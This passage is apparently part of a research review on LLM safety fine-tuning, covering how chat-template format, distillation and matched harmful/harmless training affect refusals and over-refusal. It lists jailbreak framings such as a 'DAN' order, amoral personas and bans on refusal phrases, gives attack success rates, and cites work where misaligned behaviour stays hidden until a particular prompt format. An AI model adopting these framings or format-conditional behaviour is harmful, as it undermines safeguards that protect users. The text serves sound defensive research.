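| canonical | canonical | 30.9 | 39.8 | 51.4 | 19.6 |

The large losses appeared when both the teacher and the student used the canonical template. With a plain-format teacher, a Gemma student that trained in the canonical template ended at 18.3% on SORRY-Bench, only about two points above its starting rate. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that the student's format is the main cause of the damage.

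The teacher's signal evidently matters too, because Gemma reached 53.2% when it trained on the same answers in the canonical template without a teacher. A teacher given the plain layout seems to have kept the student from reaching that figure. It may also have kept the student from learning much at all, but Budathoki and colleagues don't report answer quality for the mixed pairs, so it is impossible to tell.

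The teachers might have passed on safety damage from their own fine-tuning. An appendix describes them as fine-tuned models, and fine-tuning in the canonical template raised the 9-billion-parameter Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench from 12.1% to 46.4%. If the distillation used teachers like that one, their outputs under the canonical template would have been poor examples of safe behaviour.

### Mixing the two formats

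Budathoki and colleagues next varied the share of training examples in the canonical template and put the rest in the plain layout. Every example was still harmless, so the experiment tests how varying the format of harmless data affects refusals, not how template augmentation of refusal data does.

| Canonical share | Llama, SORRY-Bench | Llama, HarmBench | Llama, quality | Gemma, SORRY-Bench | Gemma, HarmBench | Gemma, quality |
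|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.4 | 29.8 | 24.8 | 19.2 | 14.3 | 23.6 |
| 50% | 28.2 | 23.1 | 28.6 | 38.9 | 16.9 | 29.6 |
| 80% | 29.9 | 24.5 | 28.7 | 44.4 | 18.5 | 30.2 |
| 100% | 30.9 | 39.8 | 29.0 | 51.4 | 19.6 | 30.2 |

Compared with training Gemma only on plain examples, making half the examples canonical produced about 91% of the gain in answer quality that fully canonical training gives, and about 61% of the increase in harmful answers on SORRY-Bench. Budathoki and colleagues call this limited mitigation, which is fair for Gemma. They didn't test canonical shares between zero and 50%, but since quality had nearly levelled off by 50%, a smaller share might better balance quality and safety.

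The result is encouraging for template augmentation, because a model can apparently be trained with half its examples in another format and still answer almost as well in its canonical template, at least by this measure.

Budathoki and colleagues also write that mixing formats never makes a student safer than training on plain examples only. Their results for Llama on HarmBench contradict this, as the rate was 23.1% with half the examples in each format and 29.8% with plain examples only.

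However, the 29.8% is probably an outlier. With two other distillation losses, plain training left Llama at about 12.5%, close to its original 12.2%, and canonical training left it at about 26.5%. The plain-trained student also gave harmful answers to only 17.5% of the requests when the prompt lacked the tokens that mark boundaries, and it would be surprising if a damaged template were so much safer than an intact one. If 12.5% and 26.5% are closer to the truth, the two mixed results fall between plain and canonical training, and the claim that mixing doesn't beat plain training may be right. Repeated runs with the original loss would settle the question.

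### Training in one format and deploying in another

Based on these results, Budathoki and colleagues suggest distilling in a plain layout and deploying in the canonical template when safety is the main concern. They add that this arrangement is unusual and needs testing on other kinds of data.

In the distillation table, plain training barely changed Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate in the canonical template but raised it from 19.9% to 41.0% in the plain layout. Llama's rate in the plain layout rose by 15 points and Qwen's by 13. The HarmBench results were less consistent. In the plain layout, Gemma's rate nearly doubled, but Llama's fell slightly. Much of the harm was confined to the format of the training data, so a test in the canonical template would miss it.

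Other kinds of training can hide behaviour in the same way. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of ordinary conversations and deliberately insecure code. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave bad answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 25% when a system prompt asked for the answer in a code-like layout. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) similarly reports that a trait learned under one system prompt rarely appears by default but returns easily under similar prompts. Unlike Dolly, the training data in both papers were meant to teach bad behaviour, so they are comparable only in how behaviour can stay tied to context.

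Hiding harmful behavior in another format may be good enough for a hosted service that always applies its own template, but it is a poor plan for open weights or a text-completion interface.

The advice also conflicts with the aim of template augmentation. It works to the extent that training in the plain layout doesn't affect refusals under the canonical template. But template augmentation is meant to make a model apply the same judgement about harm in every format. Later training in any one format could then disturb that shared judgement and weaken refusals under the canonical template too.

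That outcome isn't certain, because template augmentation makes refusals depend on fewer formatting cues but may not make everything the model learns later carry over to other formats. The existing separation between formats is also incomplete, since canonical training already made Gemma much less safe in the plain layout, raising its rate there from 19.9% to 71.5%.

### Would refusals trained in many templates last longer?

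No published study appears to have fine-tuned a model on harmless data after its refusals were trained under many templates. In 2024, Lyu and colleagues suggested varying the templates during safety training so that models would tolerate some template changes and respond more to safety prompts.

The closest experiment varied where in the response the refusal begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) describes training Llama 2 7B to refuse even after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The training used 256 harmful requests and a set of ordinary instructions that Llama 2 had answered. The researchers then fine-tuned this model and the original on harmless tasks. After fine-tuning on Samsum, a summarisation dataset, the attack success rate was 2.1% for the new model and 23.4% for the original. After fine-tuning on database queries, the rates were 3.8%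 and 15.4%.

Part of that advantage came from the abrupt start of the later training. When the learning rate rose gradually over the first ten steps, the original model reached only 3.8% on the summarisation task and 3.3% on the database task, compared with 0.6% and 1.5% for the new model. Varied refusals still lasted better, but the gradual start protected the original model nearly as well.

Simply adding more refusals does much less. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on either 256 or about 10,000 extra refusal examples, and both brought its attack success rate to zero. After they fine-tuned all the model's parameters on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, the rate rose to 85.7% with 256 extra refusals and 59.6% with about 10,000, compared with 75.4% with none. When they used LoRA instead, the model without extra refusals had the lowest rate,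 2.4%, compared with 24.5% and 11.0% for the other two.

Fine-tuning all parameters was harsh enough to damage other abilities. The standard model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6 to 55.0, so the highest attack rates may overstate what a careful developer would see. Even so, the results suggest that if template augmentation makes refusals more durable, the cause will be the variety of the examples, not their number. A fair test therefore needs a comparison model trained on the same number of refusals in one template.

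For such a test, researchers would train both models further on the same harmless data, once in the canonical template and once in a plain layout, then measure refusals in both formats and in a held-out one. If the plain-layout training reduced refusals in the canonical template more for the augmented model than for the other model, the conflict with Budathoki and colleagues' advice would be real.

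Developers can also try to protect refusals without choosing a special format. Fraser and colleagues had a model write its own answers to the Dolly questions, then trained it on them, which did far less harm than training on the human answers. *RefusalGuard* (2026) aims to keep the internal structure behind refusals stable during fine-tuning, and *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes writing the original model's refusal direction back into the weights afterwards.

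Adding a few refusal examples may be the easiest way to restore safety after fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and that 50 were enough after 5,000. They also found that the damaged model still had an internal signal favouring refusal, but a stronger signal favouring compliance outweighed it. They did not vary the template, so it is unknown whether ten refusals in the canonical template would also restore safety on raw prompts. A developer could easily write the same ten refusals in every format the model is likely to receive.

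## Pairing altered forms with harmless requests

If only harmful requests appear in altered formats, a model may learn to refuse any request in those formats, as the retrained Vicuna may have done. Developers can guard against this by also training on harmless requests in the same formats, paired with helpful answers. Shayegani and colleagues included such examples in every layout, but they had no comparison model trained without them, so their results don't show how much these examples matter. Other experiments make that comparison, but they alter the request's wording, for example by putting it in a role-play story, rather than the chat template.

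### How a form becomes a signal to refuse

Suppose a developer has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, and adds an altered version of each harmful one. With these invented counts, the training set looks like this:

| | Harmful (refuse) | Harmless (answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain form | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Altered form | 1,000 | 0 |

In the plain form, half of the correct responses are refusals, so the model has to use the content of the request. In the altered form, every correct response is a refusal, and a model that refuses everything in that form makes no mistakes in training. More ordinary conversations would not help, because they would all go into the top right cell. The developer has to fill the empty one. A form $f$ carries no information about whether to refuse if

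$$P(\text{harmful} \mid f) = P(\text{harmful}) \quad \text{for every form } f \text{ in the training set}$$

With 1,000 altered harmless requests added, both sides equal one half.

### One-sided training and matched training

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes the clearest test. It introduced WildJailbreak, a dataset of requests that are either plain or disguised with jailbreak tactics such as role-play. Some of the disguised requests are harmless. The researchers trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on about 300,000 ordinary instructions plus different parts of this dataset.

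In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) used the same dataset on two finished chat models. They sampled 64 answers to each disguised harmful request and kept the requests that sometimes got a harmful answer. They then trained each model to give one of its own safe answers to each of these requests. In the matched runs, they alternated these examples one for one with disguised harmless requests.

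The table shows the percentage of disguised harmless requests that each model refused. The attack success rate on disguised harmful requests is in brackets.

| Model | Without this training | Disguised harmful only | Disguised harmful and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.8 (71.0) | 54.8 (1.0) | 2.8 (2.5) |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.4 (11.5) | 78.6 (3.1) | 30.0 (7.9) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.3 (20.1) | 91.4 (0.9) | 52.4 (6.8) |

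One-sided training made all three models refuse most harmless requests in altered forms. Comparison models that Gupta and colleagues trained on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts refused only 32.4% and 17.6%, so fine-tuning in general was not the cause. Matched examples almost eliminated these refusals in Llama 2 but only reduced them in the two Llama 3 models, where attack success rates also rose by five or six points. The amount of data may explain the difference, since the Llama 2 researchers drew on 50,000 requests of each kind, while Gupta and colleagues used about 1,200.

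A test with plainly worded requests can miss the damage. The Llama 2 model that refused 54.8% of disguised harmless requests refused only 7.2% of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with 6.8% for the matched model. In Llama 3 8B, however, one-sided training also raised refusals of plainly worded harmless requests, from 4.5% to 35.7%. That model's training mixture had no ordinary instructions, while Llama 2's had 300,000 to keep it answering plain requests normally.

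Consistency training can still make a model refuse more harmless requests if the data are one-sided. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond to a disguised harmful request exactly as it had responded to the plain version. The attack success rate on one benchmark fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the share of disguised harmless requests that the model answered also fell, from 98.1% to 73.1%. Irpan and colleagues expected that adding suitable harmless examples would fix this drop, but Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that it may do so only partly.

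### The data in WIFA

*Refusing Intent, Not Form* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents WIFA, a method that combines matched examples with a loss that penalises inconsistent decisions. WIFA changes the wording and framing of the user's message but keeps each model's own chat template. It therefore tests the principle of matched examples but does not test whether refusals hold across templates.

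They started with 250 harmful requests from AdvBench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca, and put every request into seven forms:

- an academic study
- a scene in a novel
- a safety consultant's report
- a thought experiment
- an order to act as "DAN", an AI without rules
- an amoral persona
- a ban on apologies and refusal phrases

For example, one harmless training prompt tells the model that it has broken free of its rules and then asks how to reduce air pollution. Each harmful request also appears twice in a plain form, which makes 5,750 examples:

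| | Harmful (refuse) | Harmless (answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain form | 500 | 0 |
| Seven altered forms | 1,750 | 3,500 |

In WIFA's basic training set, a third of the examples in altered forms are harmful, so an altered form is poor evidence for refusing. But the set moves the one-sidedness to the plain form, which no longer has both harmful and harmless examples.

The harmful and harmless requests are also less closely matched than the counts suggest, because the wording within a form can vary with the request. In one published pair of examples, the amoral persona is "OMEGA" for the harmful request and an evil confidant for the harmless one. If such differences occur throughout the set, a model could still use them to tell the two kinds of request apart.

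The target response to an altered request restates the plain request between two markers, then repeats the model's original response to that plain request. Training on these responses teaches the model to work out what the user wants before deciding whether to help, and doesn't require a stronger model to write them.

### A loss over groups of forms

Wu and colleagues also tried adding a group loss, which compares the model's decisions about one request in three of its forms. The software reads each decision just after the restated request, where the response proper begins. It compares the most probable opening from a list of refusals, such as "Sorry", with the most probable opening from a list of answers, such as "Sure":

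$$s = \log p(\text{refusal opening}) - \log p(\text{answer opening})$$

A positive score leans towards refusing and a negative one towards answering. At a score of 5, the refusal opening is about 148 times as probable as the other. If $\bar{s}$ is the mean of the three scores, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + 0.3\,\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{var}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}\big)$$

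$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{var}} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}(s_i - \bar{s})^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = \begin{cases} \max(0,\, 5 - \bar{s}) & \text{if the request is harmful} \\ \max(0,\, 5 + \bar{s}) & \text{if it is harmless} \end{cases}$$

The variance term penalises different decisions about the same request. The anchor term pushes the mean above 5 for harmful requests and below −5 for harmless ones. Some invented scores show how they work together:

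| Request | Scores in three forms | Mean | Variance term | Anchor term | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, answered in one form | 6, 4, −1 | 3 | 8.67 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Harmful, refused in all three | 5, 6, 7 | 6 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Harmless, refused in all three | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 0 | 11 | 3.3 |

In the last row, the refusals are perfectly consistent, so only the anchor term penalises them. Both terms also mattered in the experiments. On OR-Bench, a set of 1,319 harmless requests that tend to provoke refusals, Qwen refused 74.5% after training with the variance term alone, 48.7% with the anchor term alone and 17.4% with both.

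### Results on Qwen and Llama

Wu and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, measuring safety as the percentage of harmful requests refused, averaged over five altered versions of SORRY-Bench. As a baseline, they used plain refusal training, which is standard fine-tuning on refusals.

| Training | Qwen, harmful refused | Qwen, harmless refused | Llama, harmful refused | Llama, harmless refused | Llama, MMLU |
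|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 30.9 | 65.2 |
| Plain refusal training | 36.0 | 78.9 | 53.5 | 75.4 | 62.8 |
| WIFA data alone | 63.6 | 69.7 | 41.8 | 67.4 | 50.7 |
| WIFA data, then a second stage | 63.7 | 56.0 | 46.8 | 64.3 | 61.1 |
| WIFA data with the group loss | 46.7 | 17.4 | 42.2 | 38.9 | 63.9 |

With the matched data alone, Qwen refused harmful requests far more often than after plain refusal training, but it also refused 69.7% of OR-Bench's harmless requests, up from 25.7%. Only the group loss made Qwen both safer and less prone to over-refusal.

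The size of the safety gain is doubtful, however. One of the five SORRY-Bench versions encodes the requests in a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter along the alphabet. Untrained Qwen refused 10.2% of the encoded requests according to the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge used for these figures, but 97.7% according to GPT-4o. The small model probably can't decode the cipher and writes nonsense, which the two judges classify differently.

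Without the cipher, Qwen's average refusal rate is 25.1% untrained, 42.3% after plain refusal training, 55.5% with the WIFA data alone and 34.0% with the group loss. The group loss therefore improved safety by about nine points rather than 25, and left Qwen less safe than plain refusal training did. It may also have made the model slightly more willing to answer, since refusals of SORRY-Bench's unaltered requests fell from 66.4% to 63.4%. The drop in over-refusal doesn't depend on the judge, because GPT-4o also found one, from 23.2% to 16.6%.

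Llama's results are weaker. With the WIFA data alone, Llama refused fewer harmful requests than with plain refusal training, refused nearly as many harmless ones, and lost 14.5 points on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. Qwen lost only 2.2 points with the same data. Part of Llama's drop could be a scoring problem, because the test allows 256 tokens per answer and a WIFA-trained model may use some of them to restate the question. But Llama scored 63.9 with the group loss, which uses the same kind of target.

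The cipher has the opposite effect on Llama. Without it, plain refusal training is at 43.6% and the group loss is at 44.3%, with about half the over-refusal. The group loss still raised Llama's over-refusal on OR-Bench above that of the untrained model, and it raised Mistral 7B's from 16.1% to 28.5%. Repeating the training with a second set of harmful requests again lowered over-refusal for Qwen and raised it for the other two.

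Even Qwen's result may be fragile. These runs used a margin of 5 for the anchor term. Over-refusal was 29.3% with a margin of 2.5 and 49.4% with 7.5, both above the untrained model's 25.7%. Wu and colleagues say they chose 5 before trying the others, but they report a single training run for each setting, so chance may account for some of the difference.

### Why matched data did not prevent over-refusal

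Wu and colleagues tested several parts of the method separately on Qwen. One version altered only harmful requests. All versions used the same 2,250 harmful examples.

| Harmless examples added | Restated requests in the targets | Harmful refused | Harmless refused (OR-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 38.7 | 65.6 |
| 2,000 plain | no | 40.8 | 72.7 |
| 3,500 in altered forms | no | 43.6 | 76.0 |
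| 500 plain | yes | 47.5 | 52.9 |
| 3,500 in altered forms | yes | 63.6 | 69.7 |

Altering the harmless examples increased refusals of harmful requests, but over-refusal on OR-Bench also rose, whether or not the targets restated the request. This rise is poor evidence against matching because OR-Bench's harmless requests are plainly worded, a kind that WIFA's basic set leaves out. Wu and colleagues did not measure how often the models refuse harmless requests in altered forms, which is where matching should help.

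The second training stage reused the harmful examples and added 500 plain harmless requests, which partly filled the empty cell. Over-refusal fell from 69.7% to 56.0%. A single run on both stages' data lowered it further, to 46.8%, but safety also fell. Adding 2,000 plain harmless examples did not help the model trained without restated requests, so the empty cell can't fully explain the over-refusal.

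Subject matter probably also plays a part. Alpaca's requests rarely sound dangerous, while OR-Bench's often do. A model can therefore fit WIFA's training data by refusing any request that sounds alarming, whatever its form. Liu and colleagues addressed this weakness with harmless requests built around alarming words.

Xue and colleagues give direct evidence that the content of the harmless examples matters more than their number. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each harmful training request and keep the rest, so that a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. A Llama 3 model without prior safety training refused 95.8% of school mathematics problems after refusal training that included about 22,000 Alpaca examples. When 248 of the rewritten requests replaced the Alpaca examples, it refused 1.0%. The change also lowered the refusal rate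 on OR-Bench from 99.9% to 59.2%, but raised the attack success rate on SORRY-Bench from 1.4% to 8.0%.

Xue and colleagues matched wording and subject, and WIFA matched framing. A set of harmless requests for template augmentation would need to match both template and subject, with requests that sound alarming but are harmless in every format, including the canonical one.

### Attacks absent from training

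Wu and colleagues also tested 15 families of jailbreak that WIFA's forms do not include. These are the average attack success rates in percent:

| Model | No extra training | WIFA with second stage | WIFA with group loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 48.3 | 9.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama | 31.9 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Mistral | 61.5 | 17.4 | 17.5 |

All three models became much harder to attack, but some of the attacks closely resemble the training forms. For example, AIM casts the model as an amoral chatbot, much as two of WIFA's forms do. With the group loss, AIM's success rate on Qwen fell from 88.0% to 5.0%. The success rate of AutoDAN, which searches for jailbreak prompts automatically, fell less, from 72.5% to 40.5%.

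The table also can't show that matching caused the improvement, because Wu and colleagues did not run these attacks on the models with plain refusal training or on the one trained with altered harmful requests only. Training with altered harmful requests only might have stopped as many attacks but also made the model refuse harmless role-play.

### From framing to templates

WIFA keeps the canonical template, so the tokens after the request are always present. Leong and colleagues located the judgement about harm at these tokens, and a WIFA-trained model could ignore framing perfectly and still depend on them. Having the model restate the request might help, since the plain request then appears in its own response, shortly before it refuses or complies. But a model that receives a raw prompt may continue the user's message instead of restating the request.

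Robustness to one kind of change does not reliably extend to another. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to behave consistently under one kind of pressure and tested them under others. When an attacker writes the start of the reply, the model gives more harmful answers, and training against jailbreaks cut that increase from 52 percentage points to 34. But training the model to stay calm when a user keeps rejecting its answers raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that training transfers when both situations call for the same correction and can backfire when they call for opposite ones.

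Fixed target responses may also limit transfer. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues argue in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) that models fine-tuned on such responses tend to memorise the surface forms in their training data. They had the model write its own response to the altered prompt at every step, while a frozen copy that saw the plain prompt scored each token. When users suggested a wrong answer, models trained this way adopted it 8.1% of the time, compared with 11.2% after training on fixed responses and 15.4% with no training. WIFA uses fixed responses, as did the Vicuna and vision-language experiments.

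To show that matching works for templates, researchers would need to train three models on equal numbers of examples. The first would be trained only on the canonical template, the second also on harmful requests in altered templates, and the third also on both harmful and harmless requests in altered templates. The researchers would then test all three on held-out templates, using harmful requests and harmless ones that sound alarming. Matching would have worked if the third model refused harmful requests about as often as the second and answered clearly more of the harmless ones.

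The group loss could be tested in the same experiment with little change, because it is computed from the decision in the response, whatever the template. Raw prompts, damaged markers and foreign templates can share a group, since they don't change the right response. Versions with different role markers need separate groups when the role determines whether the model should act on the request, because a variance term across them would train the model to ignore the role.
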